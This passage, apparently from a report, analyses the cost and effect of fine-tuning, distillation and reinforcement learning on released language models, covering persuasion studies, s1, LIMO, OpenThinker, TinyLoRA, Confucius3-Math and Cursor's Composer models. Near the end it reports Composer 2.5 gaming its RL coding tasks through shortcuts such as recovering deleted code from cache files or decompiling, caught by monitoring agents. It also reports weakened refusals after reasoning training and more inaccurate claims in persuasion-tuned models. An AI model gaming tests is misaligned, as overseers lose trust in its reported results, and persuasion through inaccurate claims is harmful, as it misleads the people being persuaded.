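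In this case, the later training directly opposed the misaligned behavior. A sarcastic tone or a political slant might survive much better if the later training were on something unrelated, such as math problems. Model size and the strength of the original training could also matter, so one experiment on insecure code isn't enough to estimate how durable such changes are in general.

A model can also drift back toward its old manner during a long conversation. LIMA handled several turns well only after its developers added 30 longer dialogues to its training data, which suggests that a modifier can train for conversations of moderate length with few extra examples. But that experiment measured answer quality, and a persona could fade even while the answers stay good.

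### Persuasion

Persuasiveness is harder to train than tone, because nobody can tell from reading a reply how far it will change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured it directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Most of the nearly 77,000 UK adults who took part discussed a political issue with a language model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a position on the issue before and after. The researchers compared these participants' ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

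One study tested two ways of making released models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. Across Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, this raised persuasion by 0.26 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The other method used a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of inaccurate claims also rose by about 2 points.

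Fine-tuning the small Llama model barely changed how persuasive it was, and the gain came from a proprietary reward model that chose among its replies. The experiment therefore doesn't quite support Hackenburg's statement, in a University of Oxford announcement, that fine-tuning can make small, downloadable models as persuasive as the largest proprietary ones. The reward model didn't change Llama's weights, so anyone who ran them without it would lose the gain. A modifier could probably train an open model to choose the replies, or use that model's scores for RL on the small model, but the study tested neither.

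The data were also expensive compared with the data needed to change style or persona. The 56,283 conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which adds up to about 8,400 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $12 an hour, that is around $100,000, far more than it would have cost to fine-tune a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Persuasion fits the view that people and data are the main expense much better than the view that a few examples bring out what a model can already do.

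Even so, a good part of the ability needed no training. Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. The reward model gave the Llama models about the same gain.

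## Whether a thousand worked solutions can teach reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a long attempt at a problem before it answers, often trying several approaches and rechecking its steps. DeepSeek trained R1 to do this with reinforcement learning (RL). Anyone who runs R1 can read its reasoning, so other developers could skip the RL and train their own models on that reasoning.

In this kind of distillation, the modifier collects problems, mostly from math contests, and has a teacher model such as R1 write a solution to each. They then drop the examples that look least useful and run ordinary SFT on the rest. The training works as it did for LIMA, but each example answer contains thousands of tokens of working, including false starts. If a thousand such answers are enough, changing a model's reasoning takes about as few resources as changing its tone.

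### How s1 was made

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in *s1* (2025). They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half were math problems from websites, and the rest included old contest problems, questions from standardized tests in law and logic, and 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question.

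The team then cut the set to 1,000. For quality, they dropped failed requests and badly formatted questions, leaving 51,581, and set aside 384 from sources they trusted. For difficulty, they removed every question that the 7- or 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct could answer, leaving 24,496. For diversity, they had another model sort the questions by field. They then repeatedly picked a field at random and a question from it, favoring long solutions, until they had 1,000 examples from 50 fields.

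The final thousand solutions include wrong ones because the goal was for the model to learn the process of reasoning. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the thousand correct.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. That is about twice the compute formula's estimate, and costs $19 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The table compares the result with those from other selections from the same pool. AIME 2024 is a US high-school math competition with 30 problems, MATH500 is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions.

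| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for diversity | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by all three criteria | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as training on a thousand, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. The test had only 30 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points worse to 20 points better, and the full set could have a sizable advantage that the test missed.

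When the published s1 model is about to stop reasoning, the software running it blocks the stop and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. This raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 without further training, but made the answers longer.

### Other distilled models of 2025

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer examples: 817. They started with tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small math model could solve in a few tries, then those that strong reasoning models usually got right. The researchers read candidate solutions together to decide what made a good one, and favored clear structure and frequent checking. In one experiment, they compared training on five grades of solution to the same 500 problems. The best grade led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst.

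Other teams used far more data. NovaSky trained Sky-T1 on 17,000 examples for $450, according to its announcement. DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a public set of 1.2 million examples.

The published scores aren't directly comparable, because some come from a single attempt at each problem. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, retested several of these models and averaged eight attempts. The table gives both the published and retested scores for AIME 2024. The two compute estimates apply s1's rate of 7 GPU-hours per thousand examples. They could be several times too high or too low, because the length of the solutions and the number of passes over them vary between runs.

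| Model | Examples | Base model | Training compute | Published score | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 0 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 14.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | about 6 H100-hours (estimate) | 57.1 | 53.8 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7 H100-hours | 56.7 | 35.8 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | up to $450 | 43.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | about 5,600 H100-hours (estimate) | 72.6 | 64.2 |
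| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25,000 A100-hours | 69.0 | – |

In the retest, s1 scored 21 points below its published figure, but the untrained model also scored 12 points below its own. The gain from training was therefore about 21 points, close to the 23 that s1's developers found before they added "Wait".

The choice of teacher model mattered a great deal. When R1 instead of Gemini wrote the solutions to s1's thousand questions, the resulting model, s1.1, scored 56.3 in the retest. Changing the teacher added about as much as the original fine-tuning had. But a stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues got better results with solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than with R1's, although R1 itself scored higher on most of their tests.

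Ye and colleagues also claimed that their 817 examples beat an earlier OpenThoughts set of 114,000, by 57.1 to 50.2. They had trained the comparison model themselves. Sun's team tested the OpenThoughts project's own released model, and it beat LIMO by 64.2 to 53.8.

These scores are no longer impressive. By May 2025, Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model had reached 85.1 on the same exam, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The models that earned these scores are still useful for measuring how much reasoning a given number of examples can teach.

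### How the gains shrink

To measure that, Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 AIME problems into four levels: 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on between 100 and 20,000 of R1's solutions. The last two rows of the table show released OpenThinker models, which started from the same base model but were also trained on code and science.

| Examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All |
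|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0 | 62.9 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 | 100 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0 | 64.2 |
| 1 million | 100 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0 | 71.7 |

Training on a hundred examples made the model worse. A thousand examples were enough for nearly perfect scores on the medium problems, and more data barely helped there. Accuracy on the hard problems kept rising with more data. Sun's team describes this rise as logarithmic, with a plateau at about 65%.

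On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. Going from 500 to 5,000 examples added 36 points on the hard problems, while going from 5,000 to a million, a 200-fold increase, added only 17. The gains shrank faster than they would on a logarithmic curve. It is less clear that scores level off at 65%, because that figure comes from a single model, the one trained on the most data.

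At s1's rate, training on the first thousand examples costs about $19 in computing and raises the overall score by 41 points. Training on a million costs about $19,000 and raises the score by another 16 points.

Part of the pattern follows from how the team defined the difficulty levels. It classed a problem as medium if models trained on about a thousand examples already solved it more than half the time, so it's unsurprising that a thousand examples suffice for them. Still, the team got these results with new sets of randomly chosen solutions, so the threshold doesn't depend on the particular examples in s1 or LIMO.

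They explain the slow progress on hard problems by the number of steps. If a solution needs n steps and the model gets step i right with probability sᵢ, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole problem is

P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

One hard geometry problem was split into four parts. The s1.1 model got the first two right every time, the third 87.5% of the time and the fourth 37.5% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 33%, close to the 37.5% it scored on the full problem. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time would solve the whole problem about 60% of the time, and it would need about 99% per step to reach 90%. Much of the extra data may go into making the model more reliable at steps it can already do.

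Two other results support this. A model trained on a thousand algebra solutions scored 54.1 on the whole exam, and one trained on logic puzzles scored 55.6, almost the same as the 55.7 for a mixed set. With 32 attempts per problem, the small models trained on a thousand examples solved 80 to 90% of the problems at least once, though they remained well behind R1, which reached 90% with only eight attempts.

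If fine-tuning brings out existing abilities, performance should rise steeply and then level off, and it should depend little on what the examples teach. Results on the easy and medium problems fit this view well. Results on the hard problems better fit the view that gaining new ability takes more and more training. A thousand solutions can therefore get a model to reason at length, but they don't make it reliable on long problems.

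Neither view explains the results on extremely hard problems, where training on even a million examples brought no improvement. Sun and colleagues found that R1, whose solutions the models had been trained to imitate, tended to apply familiar methods, such as coordinates in geometry, to problems that needed another approach. This was a limit of distillation from R1 in early 2025 rather than of language models in general, since STILL-3, a model that could run Python code, already solved these problems 25% of the time.

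Researchers still disagree about what the examples teach. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content improved reasoning substantially, which suggests that the model learned a format. But it also cites studies in which supervised fine-tuning expanded the set of problems a model could solve at all.

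If worked solutions teach a format, it is an unusually long one. Guha and colleagues removed the self-correction from 12,000 solutions, which cut their average length from about 11,600 tokens to 328. A model trained on the shortened solutions averaged 26.3 on four tests, compared with 51.4 for a model trained on the full ones, and it scored lower on AIME 2024 than the base model had before this training. They also searched a large collection of web text for reasoning of this kind and found hardly any. A base model could have learned the separate steps from the web, but it had probably seen few examples of problems worked through at such length.

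### Weaker base models and leaked questions

All the 32-billion-parameter models above started from Qwen2.5, whose pretraining already included a lot of mathematics. To test how much this mattered, Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. The two models have the same design and size, but the newer one had better pretraining data, especially in math and code. After training on the examples, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5.

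More examples can make up for some of a base model's weakness. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 solutions each. Llama started far behind Qwen and finished behind it, but its AIME 2024 score rose 32 points, from 4.7 to 37.0, while Qwen's rose 39, from 15.0 to 54.3. On MATH500, Llama gained more than twice as much as Qwen. A weak base therefore seems to raise the number of examples needed rather than prevent the change.

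Very small models also struggle to imitate long, complex solutions. Yu and colleagues describe remedies such as mixing in shorter solutions or using a medium-sized model as an intermediate teacher. *LIMR* (2025), which used 1,389 selected problems, concludes that RL can be particularly effective for smaller models when data is scarce. DeepSeek found the opposite when data was plentiful. Its small models trained on 800,000 examples beat those it trained directly with RL.

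A high score can also mean that the model saw the test questions earlier. Developers try to prevent this by removing training examples that resemble test questions. Guha and colleagues looked for similar wording and shared runs of 13 tokens, then checked the method on 3,092 questions they had copied or adapted from tests, of which it missed 12. But the modifier can filter only the examples they add, not the model's pretraining data. The 2024 exam took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so its problems could have been in that data.

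The 2025 exam avoids this problem because it took place after Qwen2.5 came out. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.3 on it and 69.0 on the 2024 exam, while the base model scored 8.0 and 15.0. Training thus added 45 points on the newer exam and 54 on the older one. Leaked questions or a harder exam may explain some of that difference, but leaks can't explain most of the improvement. When Sun's team repeated its experiments on the 2025 exam, it again found quick gains on medium problems and slow ones on hard problems.

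The skill can still be fragile. Guha and colleagues tested distilled models on several versions of simple word problems, changing the details but not the reasoning required. OpenThinker-32B was right almost every time on two versions and almost never on another. Ordinary models, including some more than ten times as large, did worse on average. The training had therefore helped, but it hadn't produced a method that worked regardless of the details.

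### Costs outside the training run

The $19 spent on training s1 excludes the cost of the teacher model's solutions. Guha and colleagues paid DeepSeek about $300 for every 31,600 solutions, or roughly a cent each. At that price, solutions to all 59,029 of s1's candidate questions would have cost $560, nearly 30 times as much as the training run. A researcher working on the selection for a week would cost another $2,000, assuming $50 an hour.

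For OpenThinker3-7B, the solutions also cost more than the training. Generating them with QwQ-32B took 22,000 H100-hours, or about $60,000 at $2.74 an hour. Training took 25,000 A100-hours. An A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so this equals about 8,000 H100-hours, or $22,000. The team had first run more than 1,000 experiments to decide how to build the dataset. If each experiment had needed new solutions, those solutions alone would have cost about $300,000.

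A project can save some of this money by applying those experiments' findings. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of many. Filtering out wrong answers brought no significant benefit, and having the teacher solve each question 16 times was a good way to enlarge the set. The project still has to pay for testing. A single evaluation of OpenThinker3-7B took 32 GPU-hours, more than four times as many as training s1.

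These figures support the view that data and testing cost more than the final run. But much of OpenThinker's spending on data and testing went to computing, while the Thomson project's also went to lawyers and other specialists. Math problems come with answers that software can check, and a model can write the solutions, so experts have much less to do.

The modifier doesn't pay the largest cost, which is training the teacher model. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3's base model, which DeepSeek had already paid to pretrain. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the first version, R1-Zero, which went through 10,400 steps of RL with 512 attempts at each step, or 5.3 million attempts, many of them thousands of tokens long. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Distillation is cheap for anyone who can get the teacher's solutions, because the teacher has already been trained.

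Training on reasoning can also weaken a model's refusals, which math tests don't measure. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave fully harmful answers 14.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for OpenThinker3-7B. Guha and colleagues included no safety examples, and the rate rose with each generation of their models as reasoning improved. Someone who wants to keep a model's original refusals while modifying it would probably have to add safety data.

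### Learning from the student's own attempts

In ordinary distillation, the student only practices continuing the teacher's text. When it works alone and makes a mistake that the teacher wouldn't have made, it is in a situation that its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the solution. The teacher then reads it and, at every token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next. One common version trains the student to reduce

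D = Σₜ Σᵥ P_S(v) × log [P_S(v) / P_T(v)]

Here P_S(v) and P_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position t, after the text the student has written so far. The sum is zero when the two agree everywhere. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the student gives 90% to one that leads to an error, while the teacher gives it 10%. That position adds about 1.76 to the total, using natural logarithms, and training pushes the student toward the other token. This method corrects the student at every token, whereas RL usually gives one score for a whole solution. It needs the teacher's probabilities, which usually means using a teacher with published weights.

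Alibaba used both kinds of distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models, which have between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters. The small models first trained on teachers' finished answers to learn basic reasoning, then on their own attempts, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that distillation gave better results, with a tenth of the GPU-hours, than putting each small model through the company's full four-stage post-training, which includes two rounds of RL. This was possible only because the teachers had already gone through all four stages.

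Recipes from 2026 build on this approach. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) first trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 solutions written by a teacher model, then has it make four attempts at each of 50,000 further problems. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) reports using 8 H100s for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and 32 for students with 4 or 8 billion, which is still modest hardware by the standards of large developers.

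*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compares a variant of on-policy distillation with RL. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 10.0 to above 41 on AIME 2024 within 150 training updates. RL without a teacher reached about 25 after 150 updates and 35 after 240. Standard on-policy distillation was less dependable. On logic puzzles, the student's performance collapsed midway through training and never fully caught up with the teacher's. The teachers in these experiments had already been through 105 steps of RL on the same kind of task.

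## What reinforcement learning adds and what it costs

Unlike distillation, reinforcement learning (RL) does not require a stronger teacher model. But the model being trained has to generate its own training data, and most of that data improves it very little.

### Many attempts for little information

The usual method for math and code, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then weights the attempt by how it compares with the rest of its group, meaning the other attempts at the same problem. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write this weight as

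Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If two of eight attempts are right, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Training makes every token of the two right attempts more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the scores of the eight long solutions it wrote.

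Some developers throw such groups away and generate more attempts until they have enough useful ones. For a math model from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, this meant generating three to nine times as many attempts as each training step used, according to the report *Confucius3-Math* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

Even a useful attempt returns little information. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every token of an example tells the model something. An RL attempt returns only a pass or a fail, however long it is, and that is worth at most one bit. If the model's chance of success is p, the expected information is

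H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. A model therefore needs about 12 attempts to get one bit from a problem it solves 1% of the time, and these hard problems are often the ones a modifier most wants it to learn.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of signal per token. At that rate, 5,000 tokens of ordinary text provide 15,000 bits, while an RL attempt of the same length provides at most one.

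The model has so little to learn from RL that it needs very little room to store it. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the US AI company Thinking Machines, describes an RL run on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each. That makes about 320,000 attempts, which provide at most one bit each. The smallest ordinary adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, of rank 1, has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. Even the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided no more than 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

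The experiments supported the argument. On two sets of math problems, RL on rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as RL on all the weights. Thinking Machines chose Llama because the math in Qwen's pretraining makes it harder to tell what RL adds. A larger experiment with a Qwen3 base model gave the same result on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. In SFT, by contrast, small adapters did worse than training all the weights once the dataset exceeded the adapters' capacity.

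Training an adapter instead of the full model mostly lowers the amount of hardware that someone changing the model needs at one time. Full training often takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, while adapter training takes only slightly more than running it.

### Raising a math score with 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small the adapter can get. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a layer's weights W as follows:

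W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions in the layer's existing weights, and each P is a small table of random numbers. Training leaves these fixed and adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with 13 such numbers (26 bytes in total).

It is unclear how much of that was improvement. The text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table for a second set of experiments, with baselines from another study, gives the same model 88.2%, which would make the gain about 3 points. Different prompts could explain the gap, but 76.0% is also the table's score for the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, so the text may have used the wrong model's score.

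Harder tests give a clearer picture. In the second set of experiments, the team trained the model on 8,523 difficult math problems.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters with RL gave about two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. SFT did much worse with so few parameters. With 13, it raised the GSM8K score from the 76% baseline to 83%, while RL raised it to 91%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model store every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, whereas the scores in RL isolate what matters for getting the answer right.

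They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. That fits the view that training brings out existing abilities, since a model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 26 bytes of changes. But the result depends heavily on the starting model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform as well, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. The experiments covered only math, so they don't show whether training 13 parameters would improve science or creative writing much.

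The small adapter didn't reduce the compute needed for the attempts. For GSM8K, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each, or 90,000 in all. If each attempt averaged 300 tokens and each token took eight operations per parameter, two to generate and six to train on, one H100 would need 1.2 hours at 40% utilization, or 4.6 hours at 10%, which is more realistic for RL. At $2.74 an hour, the run would cost between $3 and $13. But the team tried seven learning rates, with three runs of each, so every adapter size took 21 runs.

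### Prices from a few dollars to tens of millions

Among RL projects on released models, Composer 2 is probably the most expensive with a public cost estimate. Cursor, an AI coding tool since renamed Grok Build, launched it in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training. The table compares it with two cheaper projects.

| Project | Starting model | RL computing | Cost | Score before and after |
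|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA with 13 parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 to 5 H100-hours (estimate) | $3 to $13 (estimate) | GSM8K: 76 or 88 to 91 |
| Confucius3-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13,109 H800-hours | $26,000 | AIME 2025: 43 to 70 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | not published | $26 million to $35 million, including continued pretraining (outside estimate) | CursorBench: 36 to 61 |

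Thomson's RL stages, at about $253,000, fall between the last two.

Confucius3-Math has 14 billion parameters and is meant for Chinese schoolchildren. Wu and colleagues trained it in three stages, raising the length limit from about 4,000 tokens to 8,000 and then 16,000. The stages took 4,234, 5,470 and 3,405 processor-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the total cost was about $26,000. They say a single server with eight processors is enough, and on that server the run would take 68 days.

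The model improved on all seven tests in the report. Its score rose from 82.9 to 96.2 on the company's own test of questions from students and from 69.7 to 81.2 on AIME 2024. The starting model was already a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so these gains were in addition to those from distillation.

The $26,000 leaves out much of the work. The team first ran 150 steps of RL on each of four candidate models to choose a starting point. It kept about 540,000 problems with known answers. Of these, 330,000 came from NetEase Youdao's own business, and another modifier would have to find or buy replacements. School problems often have several parts and long written answers, so a second model had to judge the responses. Training could also go wrong in ways that wasted GPU-hours. At one point the model mixed languages within an answer. A worse problem was repetition, which started in the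 reasoning, spread to the answers and ended in an irreversible collapse. The team dealt with it by giving no credit to any response with repeated text.

It is debatable whether RL was the best use of the money. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a model of the same size trained mainly by distillation, scored 70.4 on AIME 2025 against 70.0 for Confucius3-Math, but was about 2 points behind on AIME 2024 and on a test created by Confucius3-Math's developer. However, Qwen3-14B had a stronger base model and stronger teachers. Distillation is usually cheaper for a modifier who has access to a good teacher.

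Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a released model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion active per token. It first continued the model's pretraining, mostly on code, and then used RL on a wide range of programming tasks. To make practice resemble real use, Cursor had the model work in a copy of its own product, which took more infrastructure than checking the final answer to a math problem. Each attempt got its own virtual machine, where the model could edit files, run commands and search the code. The system could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines per cluster, and the job used GPUs in three regions.

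Composer 2's largest gain was on the test closest to its training. On CursorBench, which uses tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at the command line, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it, but Moonshot reports 73.0, which would leave almost no gain.

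Continued pretraining contributed to these gains, and RL seems to depend on it. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same RL run. The versions that were better at predicting code before RL reached higher rewards.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base. Synopticon Research, an anonymous outside analyst, estimates that the base cost $8.8 million to train and that Cursor's additional training cost $26 million to $35 million. The range depends on how one reads a Cursor founder's remark about a fourfold scale-up. Robinson's figure is consistent with the lower estimate.

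For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 on the same base, the share was larger. Cursor's *Composer* product page states that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL". That includes continued pretraining, so 85% is an upper limit for RL alone. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, the company's chart divides the other 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If the shares for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 count the base in the same way, Cursor put nearly twice as much compute into Composer 2.5 as into Composer 2.

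An attempt at a coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single final score gives very little information about which step went wrong. Some of the changes for Composer 2.5 addressed this problem. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the developers inserted a short hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools. They then used on-policy distillation for that step, with the model that had seen the hint as the teacher and the same model without the hint as the student.

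Cursor also needed harder problems, because the model began to get most of its training tasks right. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For some, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it so that the tests passed. The model sometimes found shortcuts, such as recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file or decompiling Java code to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents, which add to the expense of RL at this scale.

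Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on a harder version of CursorBench, up from 52.2 for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also came close to the leading models of the time in independent coding tests by Artificial Analysis, scoring 63 against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5. Its fast mode cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude.

The main training run uses only part of the compute. In a 2026 talk, written up in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Robinson listed other uses, including side experiments, constant testing of checkpoints, and models that write tasks or judge answers. He also said Cursor wanted to pretrain its next model from scratch, to control every part of the training and make the model larger and more general.

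### Whether RL adds ability

The higher scores could mean that RL taught these models to solve new problems, or that it made them more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time. Researchers try to separate the two by allowing many attempts. A model's pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

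pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. Its pass@1 is the average, 11%. With 256 attempts it almost certainly solves the first and has a 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 99.7%. If RL then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 drops to 50%. The model is now far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

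Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models did better than their starting models in math, coding and visual reasoning when given one attempt or a few, but that the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of their training runs, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

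A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so the team read the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar in coding, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Yue and colleagues also measured, on only two problems, how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's solutions. These solutions were about as likely as the base model's own more typical answers, which suggests that RL had selected from what was already there. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning and that RL, as practiced in early 2025, did not. They left open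 whether much more RL, or RL in which a model interacts with an environment over many steps, would change the result.

The 2025 paper *ProRL* disputed the conclusion. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

The 2026 paper *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (RLVR is RL with answers that a program can verify) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them. Most of the losses occur on problems it solves only occasionally, because RL makes the model settle on one approach and drop others that sometimes worked. The paper proposes a method that preserves these rare solutions but doesn't find new ones.

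Cai and colleagues tried to add new abilities. Ordinary RL can't learn from a problem when every attempt fails, because each attempt then gets zero weight in the update. They therefore gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 problems that it barely solved or narrowly failed. A teacher model wrote solutions to these, and they trained the model on the solutions with SFT, then ran RL. They repeated this process three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over three math tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

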